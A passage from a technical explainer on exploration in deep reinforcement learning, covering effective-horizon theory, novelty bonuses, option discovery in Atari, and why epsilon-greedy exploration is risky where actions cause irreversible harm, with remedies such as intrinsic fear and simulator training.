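In the chain, this works if every right action earns a point. Random play after a right first action then earns an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or almost 2 points, and after a wrong one it earns nothing. A few random episodes are enough to tell the two first actions apart. Giving all the points at the end of the episode wouldn't change these averages. But if only the tenth right action earns a point, the averages are 1/512 and 0, and telling the actions apart takes hundreds of episodes.

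Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). At each step it does the following.

1. Try every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, play at random until the episode ends, and repeat this m times.
3. Average the total rewards for each sequence.
4. Keep the first action of the best sequence and move on to the next step.

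With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes

T² × A^k × m = T² × A^H steps, where H = k + log_A m

The *effective horizon* is the smallest H with which GORP has at least an even chance of finding the best policy. In the worst case, the number of steps any algorithm needs grows like A^T. A problem is much easier than this when H is far below T.

In Freeway, the player crosses a busy road. For the first 50 decisions, the effective horizon H is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps, and the formula using H gives about 180 million. DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million, so even the lower estimate is more than 100 times too high.

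DQN found the best policy in 117 of the 155 environments within five million steps. In those 117, the effective horizon ranked the environments by difficulty fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74 between the predicted and actual number of steps, compared with 0.15 for the worst-case formula. The results of PPO, a popular algorithm that trains a policy directly, were only slightly better at predicting DQN's, with a correlation of 0.77.

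The match is impressive because DQN doesn't run GORP. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran GORP on full-length, deterministic versions of the seven games from 2013. It beat both DQN and PPO in two games and at least one of them in three others. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extended the idea to games with randomness, though its algorithm still failed in some environments where DQN or PPO succeeded.

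The two theories disagree about *reward shaping*, which adds small rewards for progress without changing the best policy. Dann and colleagues proved that the standard form of shaping doesn't change the myopic exploration gap when values are stored in a table, and they attribute shaping's practical benefits to the initial values. The effective horizon does change with shaping. But when Laidlaw's team tested 77 shaped versions of simple grid worlds, predictions based on the effective horizon correlated at only 0.35 with the changes in DQN's learning time. A cruder measure, which counts how many steps ahead an agent has to look, reached 0.70. Neither theory therefore explains very well how shaping affects DQN.

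### Rewards for novelty

The most popular alternative to epsilon-greedy adds a bonus for unfamiliar situations:

training reward = game reward + β × bonus

The number β sets how much novelty counts. In the ten-state chain, such a bonus can lead the agent back to the farthest state it has reached. From there, it has to find only one more right action, which takes two tries on average, so it could cross the chain in about 20 episodes instead of 1,024.

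Counting visits is easy with a table but not with screen images, which rarely repeat exactly. *Pseudo-counts* use a model of how common each screen is to estimate the number of visits N, and the bonus is 1/√N. *Random network distillation* (RND) trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The bonus is the imitation error, which is large on unfamiliar screens. The *intrinsic curiosity module* (ICM) gives a bonus for errors in predicting the consequences of the agent's own actions.

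These methods had scored thousands of points in Montezuma's Revenge, but their developers had used different agents and different amounts of training. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, put them all into the same version of Rainbow and trained it on 60 games with sticky actions, five times each. They also tested noisy networks, which vary the network's weights instead of giving a bonus. These are the scores after 200 million frames in the seven games that researchers had classed as hard to explore because rewards are rare:

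| Game | Epsilon-greedy | Pseudo-counts (CTS) | RND | ICM | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Private Eye | 26,038 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Gravitar | 2,000 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,684 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
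| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −1.8 | −35.9 | −15.7 |

Every exploration bonus scored far higher than epsilon-greedy in Montezuma's Revenge. In the other six games, none had a clear advantage, and in Gravitar epsilon-greedy scored much higher than the bonuses. Over all 60 games, RND scored higher than epsilon-greedy in 25, lower in 34 and the same in one, though many of these differences are small.

Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether unsuitable settings or too little training had held the bonuses back. Researchers usually tune a bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, so the team retuned pseudo-counts and RND on five easier games. They also extended training to a billion frames. Neither change gave the bonuses a general advantage. A bonus can hurt performance because it changes the agent's objective, and in an easy game the agent may pursue novelty when it should be scoring.

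The score of 26,038 in Private Eye also shows that whether a game counts as "hard exploration" depends on the whole agent. Researchers had classed these games that way because a DQN with epsilon-greedy could not learn them. Rainbow explores in the same random way here, but it updates on several steps of reward at once and uses prioritised replay, so it can learn more from a rare success.

### Exploring with a purpose

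Other methods keep the game's own reward and make exploration more consistent. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) gives the network several sets of outputs, or *heads*, each with its own estimates of the action values. The heads start with different random weights, and each trains on its own selection of the stored transitions. The agent picks one head at random at the start of an episode and follows that head's greedy actions until the episode ends (*Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, 2018).

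If one head overestimates the value of a distant room, an agent that follows that head goes all the way there, while an epsilon-greedy agent might take one random step towards it and then turn back. If the room is worthless, training on the resulting data lowers the head's estimate. The heads' estimates become similar where there is plenty of data, so the agent explores mainly where they still differ. Osband and colleagues report faster learning than DQN in most Atari games.

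*Temporally extended epsilon-greedy*, which Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto introduced in 2020, is a smaller change. The agent repeats each random action for a randomly chosen number of decisions. An agent that steps left or right at random in a corridor takes 400 steps on average to get 20 squares from its starting point. If it repeats each choice ten times, it takes 40. Repeating actions helps when a reward lies far away in one direction, but not in a combination lock, where the right action keeps changing.

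Noisy networks put the randomness into the weights. A layer that would normally compute y = Ws + b computes

y = (W + W′ × ξ) s + (b + b′ × ξ′)

where ξ and ξ′ are fresh random numbers, and the multiplications by them are element by element. Training adjusts W′ and b′ along with the ordinary weights, so the agent can learn how much randomness is useful, whereas the designer has to set ε. In Ali Taïga and colleagues' tests, noisy networks scored higher than epsilon-greedy in 44 of the 60 games. They were the only method with a clear overall advantage, even though the bonuses beat them in Montezuma's Revenge.

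### Starting closer to the reward

An agent can also avoid much of the search by starting episodes partway through the task. Hosu and Rebedea saved 100 positions from a person's play in each of two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and started DQN's training episodes from them. In the ten-state chain, an agent that starts three steps from the end needs only three correct actions. Even if the greedy action is wrong in every state, the agent takes all three once in 8,000 episodes on average.

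When started from 100 other positions taken from human play, the trained agent averaged 379 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 1,264 in Private Eye, compared with 177 and −41 for random play. These scores are modest, and the random player's 177 points show that the test was easier than the ordinary game. The agent learned to fetch the first key, but it didn't learn to avoid monsters, because losing a life doesn't reduce the score.

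In another experiment, a second replay memory held 5.5 hours of human play and supplied half of each training batch. This raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge only to 218. Learning from a person's successful play apparently helped less than practising near the reward, although the agent given human play trained for only 15 million frames and the one that practised near the reward trained for 50 million.

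Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2019, keeps an archive of places it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there, so it doesn't have to get there again by chance. Ali Taïga and colleagues cite its score in Montezuma's Revenge as 400,000. The original version returned to a place by restoring a saved emulator state, which is impossible in most real environments.

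Agent57 combines R2D2's memory with rewards for novelty. It trains a range of policies, some that mostly seek new situations and others that mostly seek points, and learns during training which to use. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the average human score in all 57 games of the standard set, but with several orders of magnitude more play than a person needs. Q-learning can therefore learn to play Atari's hardest games well if enough copies of the game can run at once.

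### Wayfarer

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) presents Wayfarer, which is designed to explore well from a single copy of the game. It adds ten *options* to the 18 joystick actions. An option is a skill, such as going right and down a ladder, that takes over the joystick for a while. After each decision an option ends with probability 0.2, so it lasts five decisions on average. At that length, about 14 well-chosen options could cover the 70 decisions needed to reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge.

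Wayfarer learns skills without anyone specifying them. One of its three networks learns functions u that assign a number to each screen. Training makes each function change as slowly as possible over time, while requiring the functions to vary and to differ from one another. If a narrow door connects two rooms, the agent spends long periods in one room or the other and rarely goes through the door, so a slowly changing function might be close to −1 in the first room and 1 in the second.

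A second network learns two options for each of five such functions, one that increases it and one that decreases it. The reward for an increasing option over n steps is

u(screen after n steps) − u(screen now)

Walking through the door earns a reward of about 2, while wandering inside a room earns almost nothing, so the agent can learn to travel between rooms before it scores any points. As it reaches new places, the functions change and the options take it further.

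Some things on the screen, such as a timer, change slowly whatever the agent does. In Freeway, an early function tracked the two slowest cars, which the agent can't influence. Wayfarer therefore also trains the first network to predict from two screens which action the agent took. With this addition, the function tracked the agent's position on the road.

The third network, which builds on Rainbow and IQN, learns the values of all 28 choices from the game's score. It also learns from the individual joystick actions that the options take. In one run of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent favoured options just after discovering a new room and later relied more on ordinary actions there. It seems to use options to reach a place and then learn finer control from the experience.

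Lintunen and Machado trained Wayfarer five times for 200 million frames on each of ten games where progress has been slow. The average scores towards the end of training were:

| Game | Human | DQN | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 5,882 | 16,930 | 18,830 | 35,640 | 5,077 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 22.4 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 33.4 | 33.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1,829 | 4,187 |
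| Pitfall! | 6,464 | −338 | 0 | −42 | −0.1 | −3.1 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 17.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 132 | 160 | 180 | 26,287 | 34,418 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −18,482 | −14,730 | −15,883 | −29,961 | −29,709 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 1,746 | 2,055 | 1,934 | 5,829 | 1,935 |
| Surround | 6.5 | −9.4 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 50 | 0 | 435 | 0 | 1,619 |

Wayfarer outscored DQN in eight games but outscored Rainbow only in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. Its lead in those three games is so large that it still beats Rainbow overall. In Skiing it did worse than random play, which scores −17,098. The DQN, Rainbow and IQN scores come from tests without sticky actions, with smaller action sets and with information about lost lives, all of which may have helped those agents.

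Ali Taïga and colleagues' epsilon-greedy Rainbow is a stronger comparison. They tested it under rules closer to Wayfarer's, and it scored 26,038 in Private Eye and 1,592 in Venture, where the Rainbow in this table scored 160 and 0. Across the nine games in both studies, the mean human-normalised score is 49% for Wayfarer, 44% for epsilon-greedy Rainbow and 50% for Rainbow with RND. Wayfarer leads in the medians, which are 49%, 33% and 37%. Wayfarer does have an advantage over epsilon-greedy in Montezuma's Revenge, but elsewhere the advantage is much smaller than it appears in the table.

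Lintunen and Machado also removed parts of Wayfarer and trained each version three times per game for 100 million frames. Options multiplied the median score by 2.5 and the average by 1.2. Wayfarer normally explores with noisy networks as well as options. Replacing the noise with epsilon-greedy lowered the overall score, perhaps because a random pick can commit the agent to a long option at a bad moment. Lintunen and Machado took the ε schedule from earlier work instead of tuning it for Wayfarer, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to epsilon-greedy.

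Another version used options only as random exploratory moves and did not learn values for them. It did worse overall but was competitive in the games that are hardest to explore. So an epsilon-greedy agent can explore quite well if its random choices are whole skills instead of single joystick movements.

Some options were impressive. When the researchers stopped one Private Eye option from ending, it took the agent through streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes. It could reach the gun after only 6% of training. Options that Wayfarer had learned in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge also climbed ropes and avoided skulls in rooms it had never seen. Lintunen and Machado acknowledge that these are selected examples, but the results without options support them.

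In Pitfall!, an agent can explore well without scoring well. After 20% of training, Wayfarer had one option that crossed a deadly puddle, another that jumped over holes and a third that travelled underground. Yet no agent in the comparison achieved a positive average score, and Lintunen and Machado know of no agent trained on a single copy of the game that has. Random play averages −229, so agents that scored near zero had mostly learned to avoid losing points.

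Wayfarer also tends to stop improving early in games that need continual exploration. Lintunen and Machado suspect that growing weights make its updates less and less effective. When they kept the size of the weights fixed, the score in Montezuma's Revenge rose above 7,000.

### Choosing the lowest-valued action

Many recent agents still use epsilon-greedy because it is simple and requires no extra computation. *Counteractive RL* (Ezgi Korkmaz, 2026) keeps those advantages but explores by taking the action with the lowest estimated value instead of a random one.

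The argument concerns the early part of training, when the estimates are nearly meaningless. The lowest-valued action is then about as good as any other, but it produces a larger error for the network to learn from. Suppose four actions have estimated values of 5, 4, 3 and 0, no action earns an immediate reward, and the best value in the next state is also 5. With γ = 0.99, the target is 4.95. A random action has an average value of 3 and gives an average error of 1.95, while the lowest-valued action gives an error of 4.95. Korkmaz proved that the expected difference is greater than

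D − 2δ − η

where D is the gap between the average and the lowest value, here 3. The other two terms allow for differences between actions: δ for the best value in the next state, and η for the immediate reward.

Korkmaz reports a 248% improvement over the baseline algorithm in the Atari 100K setting. This is a large gain for such a simple change, but a larger error doesn't necessarily bring the agent closer to a distant reward. When the greedy action is wrong in every state of the ten-state chain, the lowest-valued action is always the right one. Even then, with ε = 0.1, the agent would succeed only once in ten billion episodes, although this is 1,024 times as often as with epsilon-greedy. With more than two actions, the rule also never tries those ranked in the middle until the ranking changes. And as the estimates improve, the lowest-valued action becomes the one the agent has most reason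 to avoid, which matters wherever a mistake does lasting harm.

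## Why epsilon-greedy exploration is unsafe where mistakes do lasting harm

In an Atari game, a random joystick move can at worst end the game, and the emulator then starts a new one. A robot that falls down a staircase because of a random action may never work again. An epsilon-greedy agent keeps taking random actions as long as ε stays above zero, so if one of those actions can do irreversible harm, the agent will almost certainly take it at some point.

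### How a small risk adds up

The argument has three premises:

1. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, every action has a probability of at least ε/K in every state, where K is the number of actions.
2. In some states, at least one action does irreversible harm.
3. Learning takes many decisions.

If a harmful action is always available, the chance that the agent takes it at least once in n decisions is at least

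risk = 1 − (1 − ε/K)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1 and 18 actions, exploration picks any given action with a probability of about 0.56% at each decision. If one action is always harmful and the agent takes it only when exploring, the chance that it has done so at least once passes 50% after 125 decisions and 99% after 827. At Atari's 15 decisions per second, that is about 8 and 55 seconds of play.

| Decisions | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
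|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 43% | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.6% | 43% |

DQN trains for far longer than this. It makes about 5.5 million random choices in a full run, so with 18 actions it picks each one at random about 300,000 times.

Few real tasks offer a fatal action at every moment, so the risk depends on how often a harmful one is available. If that happens in only one decision in 100,000, a training run like DQN's would still include about three harmful actions on average, and the chance of at least one would be 95%. At one decision in a million, the chance falls to 26%, so the argument against epsilon-greedy exploration is much weaker where opportunities for harm are extremely rare.

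Epsilon-greedy exploration is also less dangerous where harm takes several wrong actions in a row. With ε = 0.1, the chance of having picked the same harmful action at random twice in succession reaches 50% only after about 22,600 decisions, and three times in succession after about 4 million. Multiplying small probabilities makes such sequences rare, which is also why epsilon-greedy fails to find the key in Montezuma's Revenge. A car that steers the wrong way for a fifteenth of a second can often recover. The danger is greatest with single actions that nobody can undo, such as injecting a drug or opening a valve.

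These figures count only the random choices. While the estimates are still wrong, the greedy action can be harmful as well.

### Lowering epsilon

Dividing ε by ten only multiplies the time until disaster by ten, as the table shows. The agent also needs about ten times as long to try everything else, because epsilon-greedy gives a fatal action the same probability as any other non-greedy action.

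Suppose a state has 18 actions, of which one is greedy, one is fatal and 16 are harmless. As long as the greedy action stays the same, each of the other 17 is equally likely to be the last one the agent tries. The chance of trying all 16 harmless actions before the fatal one is therefore 1 in 17, whatever the value of ε. A smaller ε reduces the harm per hour, which matters once the agent has learned enough, but not the harm per discovery.

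Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this problem with a simulated six-rotor drone. At each step, their program either leaves the autopilot in control or stops the rotors and opens a parachute, which ends the flight. The parachute is the safe option, but opening it is irreversible. They judged epsilon-greedy "not viable" for this task, even with a low ε, because a flight has hundreds or thousands of steps. With two actions and ε = 0.01, the chance of a random deployment within 1,000 steps is 99.3%. To reduce it to 10%, ε would have to be about 0.0002.

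In Lazarus and colleagues' first training runs, the program opened the parachute in every episode. Changing ε made no difference, and they concluded that the random initial weights were probably to blame, so these runs are weaker evidence against epsilon-greedy than they seem. When they set the weights by hand to discourage deployment, flights ended normally. They eventually started the learning from flights controlled by a simple hand-written rule.

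### Annealing epsilon

Annealing ε, which means lowering it towards zero during training, does not make early exploration safe. DQN starts with ε at 1, when the agent has learned least, and stops lowering it at 0.1. If one of 18 actions is fatal, an agent acting fully at random has a more than 50% chance of taking it within 13 decisions, or less than a second of play.

Even a schedule that reduces ε all the way to zero remains unsafe if it preserves Q-learning's convergence guarantee, which requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that some schedules satisfy this condition and still become greedy in the limit. One example is ε = 1/t at decision t, which gives only about 18 random choices over 50 million decisions, half of them in the first 5,300. If one of 18 actions is always fatal, the risk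 of choosing it during those 50 million decisions is still 64%, and it approaches 100% as training continues because the sum of 1/t grows without limit.

With ε = 1/t², the sum has a limit and the total risk never exceeds 9%, but the agent makes fewer than two random choices on average, however long it trains. To keep the guarantee, the agent must continue making random choices forever, which makes the disaster certain in the long run.

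The guarantee makes little sense where harm is irreversible, because it requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. A car can keep driving off a bridge only if something puts it back on the road each time.

### Punishing harm in the reward

It also helps to give the agent a large negative reward for doing harm, because this lowers the estimated value of the harmful action and stops the agent from choosing it greedily. But the agent learns about the penalty only by receiving it, so a penalty of 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian changes none of its estimates until it has hit one.

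After a first accident, a network can generalise to situations that look similar, so it may not need an accident in each one. Designers can also penalise warning signs, such as driving fast near people, so that the agent learns from near misses, but this works only for dangers they have thought of.

DQN weakens the penalty further by clipping it to −1, the same as the reward for missing the ball in Pong. Even a perfectly learned penalty doesn't affect the random part of the rule, so the agent still takes an action with an estimated value of −1,000 with probability ε/K.

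### Forgetting a catastrophe

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that a DQN can also learn to avoid a disaster and later unlearn it. A table of action values keeps its entry for a fatal action until the agent takes that action again, but a network computes all its values from shared weights. Once the agent behaves well, new transitions contain few disasters, and the old ones eventually drop out of the replay memory. Further training can then change the weights until the fatal action looks attractive again.

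They demonstrated this with a game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1, and moves left or right by 0.01 plus some random noise. The reward on each turn equals the position, but a player who goes past either edge falls and the episode ends. A good policy is simply to move right below some height and left above it. DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but as training continued, it collapsed into always moving right and fell off again. On Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

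Lipton and colleagues compare this to a driverless car that would have to run people over every so often to be reminded not to.

Constant random exploration partly counteracts DQN's tendency to forget dangers. If a fatal action were always available, exploring with ε = 0.1 would add about 5,600 new examples of it to every million transitions. If the action were available in only one decision in 10,000, the average would be 0.6 examples per million, and a replay memory of that size would contain none 57% of the time. Lowering ε makes these examples even rarer, so an agent that keeps learning can become more likely to forget dangers as it explores less.

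### Intrinsic fear

The remedy that Lipton's team proposed, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that learns to recognise danger. It works as follows.

1. When a catastrophe occurs, the program stores the states just before it (the last 5, for example) in a danger memory, and the episode's earlier states in a safe memory.
2. The second network learns to estimate F(s), the probability that state s will lead to a catastrophe within that number of steps. Half of each training batch comes from the danger memory.
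3. The program subtracts a multiple of this estimate from the Q-learning target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

λ sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40, so a next state with F = 0.5 lowered the target by 20, while the reward per turn was at most 1. The danger memory never discards anything, which is practical if catastrophes are rare. Because danger states make up half of every batch, F probably overestimates the true risk, which makes the agent more cautious.

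In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, the method worked reliably only when the danger memory covered the last 20 steps before a failure. With 5 steps, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing, because the warning came too late to save the pole.

Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes more often, without the second network, and found no improvement over DQN. This should have helped if forgetting were the only problem, so the penalty for approaching danger seems to matter as well as remembering past catastrophes.

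They then tested three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear scored more than DQN and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, it scored more but lost lives about as often, perhaps because risky play earned enough points to outweigh the penalty. In Freeway, it learned quickly, while DQN scored nothing in the few thousand episodes allowed. The Freeway result is stronger evidence of faster learning than of safety, since DQN masters that game with longer training.

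If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters danger states with probability at most p, a theorem shows that the added fear lowers the agent's average reward by at most λp. With the Atari setting of λ = 0.5 and p = 2%, that limit is 0.01. With λ = 40 and the same p, it is 0.8, which guarantees little. The method is better suited to tasks where good behaviour stays well away from danger than to tasks where it does not, such as surgery.

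Intrinsic fear addresses repeated catastrophes but not the first one, because it needs examples of catastrophes to learn from. It also needs some way to recognise a catastrophe after it happens, and its agents still explore with epsilon-greedy.

### The cliff walk

An agent that remembers the danger perfectly can still walk too close to it. Sutton and Barto show this with a grid 4 squares high and 12 wide. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step earns a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff earns −100 and puts the agent back at the start.

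The shortest path runs along the edge and takes 13 steps. A path along the top row takes 17. For an agent that never slips, the edge is better by 4 points. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, however, the agent steps off the edge at random with probability 0.025 on each of the ten squares above the cliff. It has the same chance at the start, where "right" leads straight over the edge. The chance of falling during one crossing is about

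1 − 0.975¹¹ ≈ 24%

The agent earns about −50 points per episode on the path along the edge and about −22 on the path along the top row, counting the falls and the detours caused by other random steps.

Q-learning nevertheless learns to prefer the edge. Six steps from the goal, on a square above the cliff, the correct values for an agent that makes no more mistakes are −6 for right, −8 for up, −8 for left and −113 for down (the fall plus 13 steps from the start). The Q-learning target for the step leading to this square uses the highest value, −6. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes, which averages

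0.925 × (−6) + 0.025 × (−8 − 8 − 113) ≈ −8.8

The difference of 2.8 points is the expected loss from a possible slip on this one square. Over ten such squares, the loss adds up to about 28 points, far more than the 4 points lost by taking the detour. Sarsa therefore learns to walk through the upper part of the grid. The detour is worthwhile whenever ε is above about 1.5%, and DQN used 10% in training and 5% in testing.

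In Sutton and Barto's experiment, Q-learning learned the values of the best path but earned less reward than Sarsa during training. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows the same two paths with ε = 0.3. At that setting, an agent walking along the edge would have about a 58% chance of falling in one crossing.

Q-learning's value estimates include accidents caused by the environment, such as a gust of wind that sometimes pushes the agent sideways, but leave out the agent's own random steps. The estimates are therefore right for an agent that trains in a simulator and then acts greedily, but wrong for one that explores on a real cliff.

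Annealing ε removes the difference between the two methods, since both learn the edge path as ε approaches zero, and by then the edge is safe. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) compared a constant ε of 0.1 on the cliff walk with one that decreased as the agent revisited a state. Every algorithm tested earned more with the decreasing ε. In this task, though, the agent can fall repeatedly without lasting harm while ε is still high.

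An off-policy method can also learn to stay away from hazards. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) introduced G-learning, which bases its update targets on a partly random policy early in training and a greedier one later. On a cliff-walking task with ε = 0.1, G-learning avoided the cliff better than an on-policy method related to Sarsa, and it reached the correct values sooner than that method or Q-learning.

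Sarsa is safer than Q-learning here but still unsafe, because it also has to fall before it learns that falling is bad. The start is next to the cliff, so even an agent on the top path falls in about 2.6% of episodes. If a fall destroyed the agent, it would have about a 7% chance of surviving 100 episodes on the top path and about a 6% chance of surviving ten on the edge path.

### Comparing random exploration rules

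Every random exploration rule takes some risks, but epsilon-greedy is unusual in ignoring how bad an action looks. Softmax, or Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ is the temperature. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, compares the two rules for a choice between two actions, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 1. Epsilon-greedy picks the worse action 5% of the time, whether the estimated values are 1 and 9 or 4.9 and 5.1. Softmax almost never picks it in the first case and picks it 45% of the time in the second.

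Softmax therefore protects the agent only from dangers it has already learned about. While the estimates are nearly equal, softmax is riskier than epsilon-greedy. *Max-Boltzmann exploration*, which *Dealing with uncertainty* (2023) credits to Marco Wiering, combines the two rules by taking the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise drawing an action by softmax instead of uniformly.

The table below shows the chance per decision of taking a fatal action, with 18 actions, ε = 0.1 and τ = 1. Before learning, the estimates are nearly equal and the fatal action is not the greedy one. After learning, the fatal action has a value of −1, as it would with DQN's clipped rewards, and the other 17 each have a value of 5.

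| Rule | Before learning | After learning | Decisions until the learned risk reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.56% | 0.56% | 125 |
| Softmax | 5.6% | 0.015% | about 4,750 |
| Max-Boltzmann | 0.56% | 0.0015% | about 47,500 |
| Lowest-valued action with probability ε | 0% or 10% | 10% | 7 |

Max-Boltzmann is at least as safe as epsilon-greedy at both stages. Exploring with the lowest-valued action, which Ezgi Korkmaz proposed to speed up learning on Atari, is by far the worst choice here, because after learning the lowest-valued action is the fatal one. If the agent learned an unclipped value of −100 for the fatal action, softmax would almost never take it, while the risk under epsilon-greedy would stay the same.

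Softmax needs a suitable temperature, which is one reason researchers often choose epsilon-greedy anyway. *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019) recommends softmax for tasks where the worst actions have bad consequences, but trains its simulated arm with epsilon-greedy because that method is simpler.

With continuous actions, an agent can explore by adding small random numbers to its preferred action. The car in the earlier example has 19 steering settings, 5° apart. When it should drive straight ahead, epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 turns the wheel by 30° or more in 4.2% of decisions, or about once every 24. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5° does so about twice in a billion decisions.

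The noise moves the wheel more on average, by 4.0° compared with 2.4° for epsilon-greedy, but it does so in many small movements. Epsilon-greedy leaves the wheel alone most of the time and occasionally jerks it. An agent that can only apply full force in either direction, like some of the discretised robots, can't make small movements, so a random choice may reverse a motor completely.

Small noise is safer only where small changes in the action have small effects. A car a few centimetres from a wall can hit it with a 5° turn. Adding small noise to a badly wrong action still gives a badly wrong action, so the first steps of training remain dangerous.

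### Safe exploration as a research problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration among five practical problems that could cause accidents with learning machines. The paper distinguishes it from the problem of giving a machine the wrong goal. A cleaning robot with the right reward function may still push a wet mop into an electrical outlet because it doesn't yet know what will happen.

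"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes exploration as dangerous because the agent takes actions whose consequences it doesn't understand well. A video game limits how bad those consequences can be, but in the real world a bad action may destroy the agent or leave it in a state it can't get out of. Common methods such as epsilon-greedy make no attempt to avoid such actions. Neither does R-max, which assumes that anything unexplored is good.

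A little prior knowledge is often enough to tell which actions are dangerous. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers and knows enough to buy a book rather than a tiger. When exploring, an epsilon-greedy agent would choose between the two at random, even if its estimates already favoured the book.

More purposeful exploration could be worse than random steps when harm comes from repeating an action. Epsilon-greedy rarely picks the same harmful action three times in a row, but an agent that follows one mistaken set of value estimates for a whole episode, as in bootstrapped DQN, could do so the first time it tries. Epsilon-greedy is therefore not the most dangerous way to explore in every task, but it is especially bad where a single action can do lasting harm.

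Lipton and colleagues describe a robot barber that earns more reward for a closer shave. The reward encourages it to hold the blade closer to the skin and at a steeper angle, so the best shave is only a slight movement away from a serious cut.

Engineers can often prevent the worst outcomes by programming the machine to override the agent. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter that automatically gains height whenever it gets too close to the ground. *Don't do it* (2022) builds a similar idea into the exploration rule, which picks at random only among actions that pass a set of safety rules. Excluded actions no longer have a probability of at least ε/K, so harm is no longer nearly certain, provided the safety rules cover every harmful action. A helicopter near the ground can fail in only a few ways, but Amodei and colleagues think an agent running a power grid could have too many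 possible failures for anyone to list in advance.

A cleverer exploration rule cannot completely remove the conflict either. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, under an assumption about how dangerous the real environment is, an agent guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in any computable environment will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. To be sure of finding the best behaviour everywhere, the agent has to keep testing actions that might turn out well, and eventually one of them destroys or incapacitates it. The paper concludes that researchers need a goal other than guaranteed optimality. For example, an agent that accepts slightly less than the best possible reward can leave some actions untried.

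## Learning action values without dangerous trials

Q-learning is off-policy, so the actions in its training data don't have to be the agent's own random ones. They can come from a simulator, old records, a cautious controller or a person who overrides the agent, and the update rule stays the same. But if the agent isn't going to learn what is dangerous from accidents, someone has to supply that knowledge in another form.

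### Exploring in a simulator

An agent in a simulator can explore with a high ε and crash as often as necessary. Once its value estimates are good, it can act greedily in the real world, with no random actions.

The best-known example descended from DQN is a controller for stratospheric balloons, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues at Google and Loon published in 2020. Loon used the balloons to provide internet access. They can't propel themselves sideways, so to stay near one place, they must keep changing height to find a wind that blows the right way. The controller has three actions: go up, go down or stay at the same height. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its network as having seven layers of 600 units and 51 outputs per action, which approximate the spread of possible returns instead of only the average.

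The controller trained for more than a month in Loon's simulator. Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, puts this at tens of millions of simulated hours, or well over a thousand years of flying. In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon over Peru with a learned controller and another nearby with StationSeeker, the controller its engineers had refined over many years. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. Loon then tested a newer version for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours over the Pacific, where StationSeeker was known to do very well. The learned controller stayed within 50 km of the target more of the time than StationSeeker and used less power. StationSeeker tended to head straight for the centre and overshoot, while the learned controller let its balloon drift anywhere inside the 50 km circle.

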